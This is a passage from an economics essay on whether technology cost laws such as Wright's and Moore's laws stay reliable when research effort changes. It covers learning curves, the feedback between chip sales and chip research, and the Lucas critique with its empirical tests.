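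The investment may itself have resulted from learning, because managers may have discovered what equipment they lacked by building ships. Thompson argues against this on the grounds that the major investments followed new orders, and the government approved the $2.8 million on the day Calship won a contract for 109 more ships. But his own sources include some evidence for learning. The vice-chairman of the commission in charge told Congress that additional spending often came from people thinking of something new they wanted.

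The working paper concludes that almost nothing remains for learning to explain at Calship. Thompson (2001), the journal article of the same title, reports more cautiously that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new capital data and that part of the yards' productivity gains came from lower quality. Even the more cautious claim shows that a strong relationship with cumulative production can remain after controlling for time and still depend on a previously unmeasured input.

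Other studies of manufacturing differ on how much each factor contributes to productivity gains. Bahk and Gort, for example, found in 1993 that the effect of calendar time on a plant's productivity disappeared or reversed once they included the age of its equipment. Both the time trend and the experience exponent may therefore include the effects of capital, so adding a time trend does not reliably remove those effects from the exponent.

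### Research at a chemicals company

The most direct evidence on research comes from one large American company. In *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) estimated learning curves for 221 of its specialty chemicals. They used the company's detailed cost and research records, and what its staff told them, to find out why costs had fallen faster for some products than for others.

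Costs were most closely related to production experience for the products on which the company had taken specific steps to cut costs, particularly research into the production process. Production experience had not generally prompted this research or supplied the knowledge for it. In an ordinary learning curve, the savings would still have appeared as an effect of experience.

They also found that past output was related to expected future output, which suggests why research and experience go together. Suppose a $100,000 research project would save $1 on each kilogram of a chemical. The project is worth funding only if the company expects to sell more than 100,000 kilograms. Products with large past sales usually have large expected sales, so they attract more research. Production then affects costs by making research worth paying for, even if workers learn nothing from producing.

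This evidence comes from a single company, and specialty chemicals may depend unusually heavily on separate research. Research may also leave unit cost unchanged or increase it. Dosi and others found that unit costs in India's research-intensive industries tended to rise with cumulative production, which may mean that the research went into quality. An experience curve for unit cost would then not show the improvement.

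### Adding research to the equation

Energy economists have tried to measure the two effects separately with a *two-factor learning curve*. It adds a stock of knowledge, K, which the researcher builds up from past spending on research:

c = a · Q^(−b) · K^(−k).

The exponent k is the percentage fall in cost for each 1% rise in the knowledge stock. If Q and K grow at the rates g_Q and g_K, cost falls at the rate b·g_Q + k·g_K. Fitting Wright's law alone to such data gives

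fitted exponent = b + k·g_K/g_Q.

The fitted exponent therefore depends on how fast research grew relative to production. This is the first step of the argument, applied to Wright's law. A technology whose exponent stayed the same after research accelerated relative to production would be evidence against this step.

The two-factor curve could in principle settle the matter, but research and production usually grow together. Suppose a technology's cumulative production grows by 10% a year, its knowledge stock grows by 5% and its cost falls by 4%. Every row of this table fits those rates exactly.

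| b | k | Yearly fall in cost if the knowledge stock grows by 10% instead of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 7% |

Adding a time trend gives the equation a third steadily rising variable. Lafond and colleagues review two studies of energy technologies that ran into this difficulty. Papineau found in 2006 that a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience on the cost of renewable energy. Söderholm and Sundqvist saw similar changes in 2007, though not in every version of their equation. When the equation already included research, the time trend tended to absorb the effect of research and leave the experience exponent fairly stable. This gives some reason to think a time trend often stands for research, but it also means the estimated effect of research depends on whether the equation contains a trend.

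The data are also incomplete. Companies rarely publish research spending for individual products, and public budgets cover only part of the total. Even for semiconductors, Bloom and colleagues had to use patents to guess how much of a large firm's research concerned chips. Researchers must also decide how long a project takes to affect costs and how quickly old knowledge loses its value. Both choices change K, and therefore the estimate of k. Two-factor curves show what one would need to know, but they have not yet produced a reliable figure for the share due to research.

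### If research speeds up but production does not

In the last row of the table, cost falls by 1% a year because of experience and by 3% because of research. The fitted exponent in Wright's law is again 0.4. If the knowledge stock then starts growing twice as fast while cumulative production still grows by 10% a year, cost will fall by 7% a year. Wright's law will still predict 4%, because its only variable is cumulative production, which is growing at the same rate as before. After ten years, a product that started at $100 will cost $50 instead of the predicted $67.

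If the forecaster later refits the law to the new data, the exponent will be 0.7 and the learning rate 38%. The industry will seem to have become much better at learning from experience, although experience has the same effect as before. If the knowledge stock instead stopped growing, cost would fall by only 1% a year, a quarter of what the fitted law predicts.

Part of the acceleration would eventually appear in the production figures, because a cheaper product sells more. If demand has a price elasticity of 1 and would grow by 6% a year at a constant price, cumulative production would in the long run grow by about 13% a year instead of 10%, and cost would fall by 7.3% a year. Even a forecaster who knew the future production figures would predict a fall of only 5.3% a year.

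Research can also lower costs before production starts. Funk and Magee found that technologies improved significantly in the years before anyone sold them. There was hardly any production experience at that stage, so Wright's law cannot explain the improvement.

### When production can stand in for research

Defenders of Wright's law can accept most of this and still use the law, because they need not claim that workers learn everything on the job. Ayres and Martinàs, as summarised by Singh and colleagues, treat the experience curve as an indirect measure of total effort, including better designs, more capital and larger plants. On this view, production leads firms to do research, for instance because sales pay for it, and the exponent is supposed to include the effect of that research.

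This reply works if research responds to production in a stable way. Let m be the percentage rise in the knowledge stock that follows from a 1% rise in cumulative production. Wright's exponent is then b + k·m. If b is 0.1, k is 0.6 and m is 0.5, the exponent is 0.4, as in the earlier example where b was 0.1 and h was 3% a year. But if the growth of production doubles to 20% a year, the knowledge stock also grows twice as fast, and cost falls by 8% a year. In the earlier example it fell by only 5%, because the other causes did not depend on production.

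Past data would be identical in the two cases, so a forecaster has to know why research grew to tell them apart. The chemicals study supports the defenders up to a point, since expected sales gave the company a reason to do research. It also suggests that the link would fail after a single large government order, which raises cumulative production but gives a firm little reason to invest in research if nobody expects further orders. At Calship, the equipment came with new contracts, so cumulative output could be a guide to capital only while the contracts kept coming.

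The link also fails if research gets its money or its ideas from outside the product's own market, or if a firm can do much more research for each unit it sells. A model of invention shows why. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, treat a technology as a set of components that affect one another's costs. In each attempt at innovation, the model picks a component at random and draws new costs for it and for the components that depend on it. It keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. As costs decline, successful changes become rarer, and the cost of the whole technology ends up following a power law:

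cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γ·d)).

Here d is the number of components that each change affects, including the one picked, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γ·d is 3, the exponent is one third and cost falls by about 20% with each doubling of attempts, much like a typical experience curve.

In this model, cost falls as the number of attempts grows. McNerney and colleagues derive Wright's law from it by assuming a fixed amount of output for each attempt. That may be reasonable for a factory that tries out changes on its own production line. But if engineers can test designs in a simulation, the number of attempts need not depend on output. Ten times as many attempts would then cut cost by more than half without the factory producing any more units.

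## Whether research effort was ever independent of the technology

Engineers use computers to simulate chip designs, so better chips can help develop the next generation of chips, and their sales can help pay for it. The second step of the argument rests on the assumption that this feedback was absent, or too small to matter, in the years that forecasters used to fit their trends. To test that assumption, one first has to decide what kind of independence a trend requires.

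### Three meanings of exogenous

The standard definitions are those that Engle, Hendry and Richard gave in *Exogeneity* (1983). They treat a variable as exogenous for a particular purpose, so the same variable may qualify for one use and not for another. Applied to chips, the definitions start by splitting the joint behaviour of research effort R and the growth rate of chip density g into two parts:

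D(g, R | past) = D(g | R, past; φ₁) · D(R | past; φ₂).

D is a probability distribution, and "past" means the earlier values of both variables. The parameters φ₁, which include λ and β from the idea production function, describe how much progress a given amount of research produces. The parameters φ₂ describe how firms decide how much research to do.

Research effort is *weakly exogenous* for λ and β if one can estimate them without modelling how firms set their budgets. This requires that λ and β depend only on φ₁, and that knowing φ₂ would not narrow down the possible values of φ₁. Weak exogeneity could hold if chip firms based each year's budget on the previous year's sales, but it would fail if they raised their budgets whenever they saw a breakthrough coming. Research would then be high in lucky years, and a regression would attribute to research some progress that was due to luck.

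*Strong exogeneity* also requires that the technology's past not help predict research effort once past effort is known. For example, knowing how far chips had advanced would not improve a forecast of next year's chip research budget based on past budgets. This condition fails if better chips bring in money for research.

*Super exogeneity* combines weak exogeneity with invariance, which means that the parameters λ and β must stay the same when the process that generates research effort changes, for instance when a government starts to pay for half of all chip research. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, point out that no process can be invariant to every possible change, so anyone who claims super exogeneity has to name the changes it covers. The returns to research might stay the same after a government grant but change with the arrival of AI researchers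 who all try the same ideas.

| Use of a technology law | Exogeneity that research effort needs |
|---|---|
| Describing how much past research contributed | Weak |
| Forecasting progress from a path of research fixed in advance | Strong |
| Predicting the effect of a change in how research is funded or done | Super |

A forecaster who only extends a Moore's law trend needs none of the three, as long as research effort keeps growing as it did before, whatever the reason.

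Super exogeneity does not require strong exogeneity. Chip budgets may follow sales closely while λ and β remain the same under any new source of funding. Past feedback is therefore evidence against strong exogeneity, but it doesn't show whether the returns to research would stay the same under a new regime.

Past chip data are also poorly suited to answering that question. A test of super exogeneity checks whether the relationship shifted when the input shifted suddenly, but chip research mostly grew smoothly. Even large changes can go undetected if averages stay the same. Hendry and Santos simulated a system of two variables and changed all its coefficients three quarters of the way through, while keeping the long-run averages the same. A standard test for a break detected the change in less than 13% of runs.

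### Money from chip sales

A technology can affect its own research by providing money or tools, or by doing the researchers' work. The effect of money is clearest in the data. Companies paid for $45.5 billion of the $47.4 billion of research that the semiconductor manufacturing industry carried out in the United States in 2021, according to NCSES, a US government statistics agency. Most of the industry's research therefore depends on what companies earn or can raise from investors.

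The market research firm IC Insights found that worldwide semiconductor research spending grew by 14.5% a year from 1978 to 2018, while revenue grew by 12.0% (Design & Reuse, *Semiconductor R&D Spending Will Step Up After Slowing*, 2019). At those rates, research spending rose about 225-fold over the forty years and revenue about 93-fold. (The effective number of researchers rose only 18-fold over a similar period, partly because wages rose too.) On a logarithmic scale, revenue growth matched about five sixths of the growth in research spending. The rest came from firms spending a larger share of their revenue on research. These figures leave out equipment suppliers, universities and government laboratories, so they cover little of the research that chip sales did not fund.

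Other figures show the same pattern. TSMC's research spending grew by 25% a year from 1998 to 2012 and its sales by 19%, according to Design & Reuse. Among American chip firms, research spending grew by 7.5% a year and sales by 6.7% between 2001 and 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 SIA Factbook* (2025). In 2024 these firms spent $70.0 billion on research, or 22% of their sales.

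However, research spending hardly follows sales from one year to the next. When the world chip market shrank by 12% in 2019, research spending fell by only 1%, according to Semiconductor Digest. When revenue from memory chips surged in 2017 and 2018, research spending did not keep up and fell to 13.0% of sales, according to EDACafe (2020). Research spending and sales grew together for forty years, but yearly changes alone could make them look nearly independent. The yearly link is probably weak because managers plan research around the sales they expect over several years, as they did at the chemicals company that Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied.

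The long-run pattern does not prove that sales cause research, because research also creates the products that firms sell, and both could have followed the general growth of electronics. In a trade policy submission reported by Opportimes, the Semiconductor Industry Association argued that sales abroad enable American firms to reinvest about 20% of their revenue in research. The association was asking for better access to foreign markets, so it had reason to stress the link between sales and research. But the claim is plausible for firms that pay for nearly all their own research.

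### Whether cheaper chips raise revenue

For the money channel to produce feedback, better chips must also increase revenue, and this does not follow automatically. A fall in price means that firms earn less on each unit, so revenue rises only if buyers respond by purchasing much more. With a price elasticity of demand of ε, a 1% fall in price changes revenue by about (ε − 1)%. Suppose that firms always spend the same share of revenue on research, and that the price of a given amount of performance falls by 1% for each 1% improvement in the technology. The feedback share is then

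s = ε − 1.

An elasticity of 1.1 gives a feedback share of 0.1. At an elasticity of 1, cheaper chips sell in larger numbers but bring in no extra money, so the feedback is zero. Below 1, progress shrinks the research budget.

The revenue figures from IC Insights give a rough upper limit for the long-run elasticity. Revenue grew by 12% a year while transistor counts grew by about 35%. If the price of a transistor fell as fast as the number on a chip rose, each 1% of progress raised revenue by at most about a third of 1%, which implies an elasticity of at most about 1.3. This assumes that revenue would not have shrunk if prices had stayed the same. The true elasticity is probably lower, because inflation and rising incomes would have increased revenue anyway.

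Memory chips give some idea of how buyers respond to price changes over shorter periods. In Tezzaron's *DRAM Pricing*, a paper from a chip vendor, the number of bits sold rises every year, while dollar sales are erratic because prices swing. If dollar sales fall in a year when buyers buy more bits, the price must have fallen by a larger factor than the quantity rose. Unless demand also weakened for some other reason, the price elasticity of demand that year is below 1.

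Over longer periods, buyers can respond in more ways. Flamm (1993), in *Measurement of DRAM Prices*, considered cheaper memory a likely major cause of the fall in computer prices. Cheaper computers attracted new users and new software, which needed more memory, but this took years. The long-run elasticity is therefore probably higher than the yearly swings suggest.

Demand also grew for reasons that had little to do with progress in chips. Siebert and Zulehner (2008), in *The Impact of Innovation and Market Demand on Market Structure*, study memory makers from 1974 to 2004 and describe demand as rising steadily while the pace of innovation declined. If innovation had been the only source of new demand, demand would probably have slowed too. This evidence is only suggestive because their comparison does not separate the sources of demand growth.

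The boom of 2026 is a clearer case of revenue growing without cheaper chips. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, the industry's statistics body, expects memory sales to rise from $230 billion in 2025 to $1,023 billion in 2026, according to Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs* (2026). It attributes the rise to demand from AI data centres and higher average prices. In Network World's *AI is turning the semiconductor market into a $1.6 trillion industry* (2026), an analyst at the research firm Gartner expects the price rises to destroy or delay demand outside AI into 2028.

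Whether an input counts as exogenous depends on which technologies the forecast covers. In a forecast of memory chips alone, most of this new money is exogenous because it comes from progress in AI, not in memory. But if the forecast covers AI systems together with the hardware they run on, the same money is feedback, because better AI increases chip sales, and those sales pay for research that makes AI cheaper to run.

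### Tools and the 2008 Intel exchange

Chips also improve the tools of chip research. Engineers use computers to lay out circuits, check designs for errors before a factory makes them, and model the physics of new manufacturing processes. Faster computers let the same engineers try more designs. Spending figures mostly leave out this gain, and the omission can also bias estimates of β.

In a 2008 blog post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about their design. He expected little change, with the doubling time perhaps going from 18 months to 19 with the older computers and to 17 with the newer ones. He argued that computing power did not limit how fast the engineers worked, and that Intel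 probably spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers for them. He did not work at Intel and invited anyone who did to correct him.

His guess implies a very small feedback share. At a doubling every 18 months, computers improve about 100-fold in ten years. If engineers are only about 5% slower with computers a hundred times worse, each 1% improvement in computers raises effective research by about 0.01%.

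A former Intel employee disagreed in the comments. He had worked for two years in process engineering, which develops manufacturing methods, and ran an AI laboratory there. He thought more computing power sped up progress, probably almost linearly. He estimated that design speed would scale closely with computing power, so computers from ten years ahead would make design hundreds of times faster. He noted in support that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. He added that Intel could not simply replace fast processors with many slow ones, because software that runs well on many processors was hard to write and harder to change.

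He was much less certain about manufacturing. Smaller transistors require physical experiments, and faster computers would not speed up many of these. He thought more computing power would probably have helped too, but to be cautious he assumed it had no effect. Since the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, this assumption leaves the original form of Moore's law almost unchanged. Intel would design chips faster and more boldly without fitting many more components on them. The slope itself would change only if manufacturing research also scaled with computing power, which he called a very big "if".

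The two men therefore disagreed more about chip design than about transistor counts. Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted that he had not known how much Intel depended on physical simulation.

The reply is informed testimony from one person, who gave rough guesses and warned that he had never been a process designer. Design cycles could also have stayed the same length because chip firms hired many more engineers over the same decades. Another commenter asked how much of Moore's law was due to this growth in staff, but the former employee did not estimate it. Still, his account shows that one can't assume the contribution of tools to be negligible just because computers cost less than engineers.

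### When the technology does the research

Better tools let an engineer get more done, but the firm still needs the engineer. With substitution, the technology does work that would otherwise require another researcher. This difference affects how the feedback develops over time.

Suppose that total research effort is the sum of human work H and machine work M, that either can replace the other, and that machine work rises by 1% for each 1% improvement in the technology. The feedback share then equals the share of research that machines do:

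s = M/(H + M).

If machines do 1% of the work, a 1% better technology raises total effort by only 0.01%. But if machine work grows by 35% a year and human work by 7%, machines will do half of the research after about 16 years, and a 1% better technology will then raise total effort by 0.5%. Feedback through substitution can therefore be negligible for a long time and later become strong, even if the underlying relationship does not change. A forecaster who measured it early would underestimate its later size.

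This simple sum is an extreme case. If some tasks need people or physical experiments, those tasks become the bottleneck, and additional machine work adds less and less. Some substitution also happened in the past, when design software took over layout work that draughtsmen had done by hand. But the software did not choose research problems or interpret failed experiments, so the number of engineers still limited how much research a firm could do.

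### What is left of the premise

Research effort was probably never fully independent of the technology. Chip firms paid for most of their research themselves, their research budgets grew with sales over four decades, and better chips probably accounted for part of those sales. Engineers also designed each generation of chips on computers built with the previous one.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that human labour limited research and that the supply of this labour grew largely for reasons other than progress in chips. Universities trained more engineers as populations and incomes grew, and firms in Taiwan and South Korea brought new workforces into the industry. Better chips could give firms the money to hire engineers, but could not themselves add to the supply of trained engineers. The first part of the claim is firmer than the second, because how many of the available engineers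 went into chips depended on pay and therefore partly on chip sales.

Yudkowsky also raised the possibility in the 2008 discussion that the target rate of progress determined research effort, rather than the reverse. Chip firms may have aimed for a certain percentage improvement in each generation and spent only what it took to achieve it, hiring more people as progress became harder. Effort would then have grown by 7% a year because firms were aiming for 35%, and even weak exogeneity would fail. If AI made research cheaper, such firms might keep the old pace and cut their research spending, so the slope would persist. Competition makes this less likely, since a firm that could afford to move faster than its rivals would have good reason to.

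### Feedback inside a fitted slope

Any past feedback is already part of the fitted slope, and this is no obstacle to forecasting as long as the feedback stays equally strong. To see what happens when it changes, let x be the growth rate of research effort due to outside causes. Total effort then grows at the rate

g_R = x + s·g_A,

where g_A is the growth rate of the technology. In the long run g_A = r·g_R, and combining the two equations gives

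g_A = r·x/(1 − r·s).

This holds only while r·s is below 1. For chips, with returns to research of 5 and effort growing 7% a year, a feedback share of 0.2 would account for all of the growth in effort. Smaller values leave room for outside causes. The table raises the feedback share by 0.05 in each of three combinations that fit the past equally well. It sets λ to 1 and covers feedback through research budgets, which the measured growth in effort includes.

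| Past feedback share | Growth in effort from outside causes | Past slope | Growth rate 10 years after the change | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 35% | 40% | 43% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 5.25% | 35% | 41% | 45% | 53% |
| 0.10 | 3.5% | 35% | 41% | 47% | 70% |

The same increase in feedback eventually has a much larger effect if feedback was already present, because each additional gain then leads to more research than before. Past feedback therefore makes the old slope less reliable in the long run. The three cases are nearly indistinguishable during the first decade, because in each one the change initially adds 1.75 percentage points to the yearly growth of research effort, and the differences build up slowly.

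Feedback can also weaken. Suppose the feedback share was 0.10 and the elasticity of demand then fell to 1, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one. Cheaper chips would no longer increase research budgets. Annual growth in chip performance would fall from 35% to 27% after ten years, and to 17.5% in the long run, even if outside causes continued to add 3.5% a year to research effort.

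Outside causes can also change. In the IC Insights figures, research spending grew by only 3.3% a year from 2008 to 2013 and 3.6% a year from 2013 to 2018, without adjusting for rising wages. The firm attributes much of this slowdown to mergers, which allowed chip makers to cut overlapping research. A trend fitted to the decades before 2008 would reflect the faster research growth of those years. The idea production function implies that the trend's slope would decline only gradually after the faster growth ended.

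## The Lucas critique in economics

Economists have worried since the 1930s about fitted relationships that fail when the process behind their inputs changes. The best-known form concerns government policy. By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to predict the effects of taxes, spending and interest rates. The major models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such models could not predict the effects of a new policy even if economists had estimated them perfectly.

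### The form of the argument

Lucas wrote the standard model as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, shock).

Here y describes the state of the economy, such as investment and output, and x contains inputs from outside the model, such as tax rates. F is the form of the relationship, and θ is the set of numbers economists estimate from past data. (This θ is unrelated to the constant in the idea production function.) To evaluate a policy, the economist inserts a new path for x and calculates y, keeping θ the same.

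Lucas objected to keeping θ the same. θ describes how firms and households behave, and their behaviour depends partly on what they expect x to be in future. Those expectations depend in turn on the rule by which the government sets x. If we call this rule G, the model becomes

x(t) = G(y(t), shock),

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(G), shock).

A new rule changes both the path of x and θ, but the standard method accounts only for the change in the path of x. More data collected under the old rule would not help, because the estimates may already be exactly right for that rule.

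### A tax credit that firms expect to end

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such policies, treating every tax change as permanent. But governments often introduce a credit to persuade firms to invest now instead of later, and this works only if firms expect the credit to end.

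If a machine costs $100, and interest is 14% a year and depreciation 15% (the rates Lucas used), owning it for a year without a credit costs $14 in interest and $15 in depreciation, or $29 in total. How a 10% credit changes this cost depends on what firms expect.

1. If the credit is permanent, machines cost $90 both now and later. The yearly cost falls by a tenth, to $26.10.
2. If the credit will end after a year, the firm pays $90 now, or $102.60 with interest. A year later new machines cost $100 again, so the remaining 85% of this one is worth $85. The year has cost the firm only $17.60.
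3. If there is no credit now but a one-in-five chance of one next year, the expected price of a new machine next year is $98. The remaining 85% of a machine bought today will then be worth $83.30 on average, so the yearly cost rises to $30.70.

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to the fall in this yearly cost. The measured effect of the same credit therefore depends on the rule firms expect the government to follow.

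| Rule that firms expect | Yearly cost without the credit | Yearly cost with the credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit is rare, but permanent once introduced | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Credit lasts one year and returns after five years on average | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| Credit comes and goes in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

Let p be the chance that an existing credit continues next year, and q the chance that the government introduces one when there is none. With interest rate i and depreciation rate δ, the difference for each dollar of credit is

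1 + i + (q − p)·(1 − δ).

The coefficient that an economist would estimate for firms includes p and q, which describe the government's behaviour. Hall and Jorgenson's method corresponds to the first row. Under the other two rules, the true effect is about 4.5 and 7 times as large, respectively.

Lucas assumed that firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, and he expected the 4.5 figure to be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays. He also doubted that anyone could calculate the exact effect of the American credit of 1962, because the policy was new and firms had no established rule to base their expectations on.

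### Why good forecasts are weak evidence

Suppose a government has followed the second rule for decades. An economist who compares years with and without the credit will estimate the effect of a $13.10 fall in yearly cost, and can use that estimate to forecast investment whenever the credit returns. One year, while there is no credit, the government introduces a permanent one. The economist again predicts the effect of a $13.10 fall, but the cost falls by only $4.60, from $30.70 to $26.10. The prediction is nearly three times too large, and the economist could not have foreseen the error from the earlier forecasts, which were accurate.

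Lucas accepted that the large models forecast well over short periods and would probably improve. But he noted that forecasters achieved this partly by departing from their own theory. They rarely used data from before 1947, and if an equation's forecasts had been too high or too low for several periods in a row, they adjusted its constant to compensate. These habits make sense if the model's parameters θ drift over time. If they drift as a random walk, uncertainty about their future values grows without limit, so a forecaster can be accurate about the next quarter and know almost nothing about the long-run effect of a policy.

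The dispute over inflation had the same structure. The Phillips curve is a statistical relationship in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, firms see the price of their own product but not the general price level, so they mistake part of a general rise in prices for higher demand for what they make. This gives

output above trend = k · V/(V + W) · (inflation − expected inflation).

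V is the variance of prices between markets, W is the variance of the general price level around what firms expected, and k measures how strongly firms respond when they think their relative price has risen. If inflation has averaged 2% for years, output rises in a year when inflation reaches 4%. A line fitted to such data suggests that permanent inflation of 4% would keep output higher. But once firms expect 4%, the last bracket is zero and the gain disappears.

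The slope also depends on policy. If V and W start equal and erratic policy quadruples W, the slope falls from k/2 to k/5.

Lucas thought that some parameters drifted for reasons other than expectations. One example was technological change, which he thought shifted production roughly as a random walk. Farmer and Lafond later made a similar assumption about the costs of individual technologies. Lucas's version of the critique therefore applies to technology laws only where firms base their research on expectations, though an older version applies more widely.

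### Autonomy, the older idea

In *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, a memorandum for the League of Nations, Frisch (1938) discussed why some economic relationships hold up better than others when conditions change. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, took the term "autonomy" from Frisch and explained it with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relationship between throttle pressure and top speed, which is enough to drive at a chosen speed on that road. But the driver learns nothing from it about how the engine works, and the relationship may fail as soon as any part of the car changes.

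Haavelmo said that such a relationship has little autonomy, because it holds only while many others hold too. A relationship is more autonomous the more kinds of change it would survive. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are much more autonomous, since each describes one part of the mechanism and holds whatever happens to the rest.

Nobody in this example has to expect anything. The same is true of a second case in Haavelmo's book, which is closer to the technology laws. Suppose two quantities both follow straight trends over time, u = m·t and v = n·t. Then

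u = (m/n)·v

fits the data perfectly, even if v has no effect on u. If somebody moves v off its trend, there is no reason for the equation to hold, and its past accuracy means nothing. Sahal's derivation of Wright's law has this form, with u as the fall in the logarithm of cost and v as the rise in the logarithm of cumulative production.

The fitted relationship can even have the wrong sign. In another of Haavelmo's examples, a higher interest rate discourages borrowing and so slows the rise in prices. But the banks' rule is to raise rates whenever they lend more than they receive in savings, which is also when prices rise. In the data, interest rates and prices therefore rise together. A government that concluded that higher rates cause higher prices would cut rates to fight inflation and make it worse.

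Haavelmo warned that economists cannot recognise an autonomous relationship from its equation or by any formal method. They need to know how the mechanism works. He also distinguished a factor's *potential influence*, the effect it would have if it changed, from its *factual influence*, the effect it had in a particular dataset. A factor that hardly varied in the past can seem irrelevant and still break the relationship later. Economists who find that a simple equation fits are then tempted to discard the part of the theory that would have explained the break.

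### When a fitted relationship is enough

Lucas credited Jacob Marschak, among others, with anticipating his criticism. Marschak had argued in 1953 that structural knowledge becomes necessary when somebody expects or intends to change the structure. Until then, the fitted relationship is enough for forecasting. Even after a change, many questions can be answered with only certain combinations of structural parameters, which are often easier to estimate than the individual parameters.

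For example, the response of investment to the tax credit depends on how strongly demand for the product reacts to its price and on how much output each machine produces. But in Lucas's equations these two numbers affect the response only through a single combination. An economist who has estimated that combination under one rule can predict the effect of another by changing p and q. Similarly, predicting how faster growth in chip research would change the long-run slope of Moore's law requires only r, not λ and β separately, provided that r stays the same.

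If a government has often made similar policy changes before, economists can estimate the effect of a new one directly from those cases. The effects of untried policies are harder to predict. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, counts work on how causal parameters help with such predictions among the major contributions of twentieth-century econometrics.

### The search for evidence

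Economists disagreed about how much the critique mattered in practice. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how Keynesian economists in the 1970s and 1980s rejected it as a general principle with little relevance to practical work, and supported their view with econometric investigations.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical support for the critique in them. They also tested for super exogeneity, and so for invariance, in an equation for British money demand. They concluded that the result refuted the critique in that case, and cited many similar results for other relationships.

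A review of citations can show that economists have rarely demonstrated the problem, but many who cite a paper never test its claims. The meta-analysis *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) found some apparent support for the critique in the literature, but none after discounting models with questionable specifications. This result depends heavily on which models count as questionable, since an equation may look badly specified precisely because its parameters change with policy.

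Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, asked whether the tests could have detected the problem if it existed. Using a real-business-cycle model, an artificial economy in which people plan ahead, he confirmed that the critique mattered quantitatively, but the super exogeneity test could not detect the effect in small samples. If this also holds for real data, many of the reported refutations are weak evidence against the critique.

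### Sixty years of simulated Federal Reserve policy

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, considered Lindé's artificial economy unrealistic and built one using estimates from American data. He wanted to explain why simple models that ignored expectations often seemed to remain stable even when the Federal Reserve appeared to change its policy rule substantially around 1980. John Taylor estimated, for example, that the Fed raised interest rates by 0.81 percentage points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997.

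Rudebusch simulated 30 years of quarterly data under an early rule and 30 under a later one. The firms and households in his simulated economy looked ahead to varying degrees and understood each new rule immediately. He then fitted a simple model of output and inflation that used only past values, and applied the Chow test, a standard test for a statistical break, at the date when the rule changed. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination. Even if nothing changes, the test should falsely detect a break in about 5% of samples.

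The table shows how often it found a break in the output equation. The rows use changes in the Fed's rule based on work by Taylor; Clarida, Galí and Gertler; and Estrella and Fuhrer (*Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, 1999). In the last column, output is about twice as sensitive to interest rates as in the others.

| Change in the Fed's rule | Modestly forward-looking | Very forward-looking | Extremely forward-looking | Very forward-looking, high interest sensitivity |
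|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 6.1% | 9.1% | 6.0% | 14.7% |
| Clarida, Galí and Gertler | 8.8% | 15.8% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Estrella and Fuhrer | 7.6% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 45.4% |

With ordinary interest sensitivity, the median across the output and inflation equations was 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate. The economy where people looked furthest ahead returned to normal very quickly after a shock under any rule, so the effect was not largest there.

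Lindé and Rudebusch therefore agree that tests would usually miss the effect. They disagree about why. Rudebusch argues that the coefficients really did change little, and he shows that the fitted models gave similar responses to a single shock. However, small changes can matter more for a lasting policy. In the very forward-looking economy, the four coefficients on past inflation added up to 0.90 on average under one rule and 0.72 under another. The coefficients on output were 0.26 and 0.22. If a government could hold output 1% above its normal level forever, the fitted inflation equation would put the eventual rise in inflation at

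0.26/(1 − 0.90) = 2.6 points, or 0.22/(1 − 0.72) = 0.8 points.

Two equations that a standard test can barely distinguish thus give answers to a long-run question that differ by a factor of three. This again illustrates Lucas's distinction between forecasting and policy evaluation, although the data were meant to show that his critique had little practical importance.

The simulation also left out any move from an unstable policy to a stable one, which may have been the most important change of the period. Rudebusch's simulated economy becomes unstable if the Fed raises interest rates by less than inflation, as Taylor's early estimate implies it did. He therefore increased the early response to inflation from 0.81 to 1.1 and the later one from 1.53 to 2.1, which kept the size of the change roughly the same.

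### Deep parameters that drift

Lucas's paper encouraged economists to build models from "deep" parameters, which describe tastes and technology and are supposed to stay the same under any policy. These parameters have not always been stable either. Rudebusch lists three kinds of model that failed stability tests:

- an equation for investment based on the condition that firms cannot gain by shifting investment between periods;
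- a model of the whole economy in which firms and households explicitly optimise;
- the very forward-looking model that Estrella and Fuhrer tested.

Rudebusch uses these failures to answer the objection that the tests are too weak. Since the tests can detect instability in some models, passing them is some evidence of stability. But it is weak evidence about whether the Lucas critique applies, because a badly wrong model may be far easier to reject than one whose coefficients shift moderately with policy.

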